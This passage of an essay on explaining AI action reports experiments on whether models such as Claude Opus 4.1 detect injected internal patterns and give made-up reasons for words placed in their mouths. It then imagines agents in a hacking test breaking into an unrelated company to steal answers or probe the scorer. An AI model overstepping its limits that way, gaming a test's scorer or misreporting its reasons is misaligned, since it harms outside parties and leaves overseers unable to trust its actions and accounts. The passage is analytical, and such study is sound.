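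In one experiment, researchers recorded the internal pattern that a model produced for a word, then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. They told the model that they might do this and asked whether it noticed anything. Even at the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the pattern and named the right word only about 20 per cent of the time. These successes were probably not lucky guesses, because most of the models consistently denied noticing anything when no pattern was added.

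Another experiment bears more directly on Anscombe's question. The researchers asked a model for the first word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When they asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally said it had been an accident, which is one way of rejecting the question "Why?". But if they also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before the word appeared, it often accepted the word as its own. Adding the pattern afterwards didn't have a similar effect.

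The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state, not only on what was plausible given the text, which is some reason to take such answers seriously. But when the model accepted "bread", it also made up a story about why the word had come to mind, much as people did when they explained choosing a face they had rejected. A model might therefore be right that it meant to do something but wrong about why. The researchers describe the ability as highly unreliable and dependent on context. They tested models that are now more than a year old, and expect that the ability may improve as models do.

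### An imagined break-in

We might also have to explain more serious actions than rhyming. Suppose a group of AI agents, during a test of their hacking abilities, broke into a company unrelated to the test.

An obvious explanation is that the agents were breaking in because they were stealing the answers to the test. They may instead have been breaking in because they were finding out how the test's scorer worked. Both explain one thing the agents did by something further they were doing, but we would expect different behaviour from each. Agents that only wanted the answers should have stopped looking once they had them, or ignored files that described the scoring and contained no answers. Agents that wanted to understand the scorer should have kept looking after finding the answers and read the files about scoring.

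If the agents had written to each other mostly about the scorer, that would suggest they wanted to understand it. It wouldn't settle the matter, because different agents may have had different aims. Messages that agents send each other while they work are probably better evidence than explanations they give an investigator later, but the messages may still not reflect what produced the behaviour. And if the agents were trying to understand the scorer, they may have been doing so to get a higher score, in which case the explanation is non-final and we can ask "Why?" again.

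Following Ward and colleagues' definition, researchers could repeat the test in a sealed simulation and tell the agents at the start exactly how the scorer works. If the agents then left the simulated company alone, that would support the idea that they originally broke in to understand the scorer. If they broke in anyway, they may have had another aim, or they may not have believed what the researchers told them.
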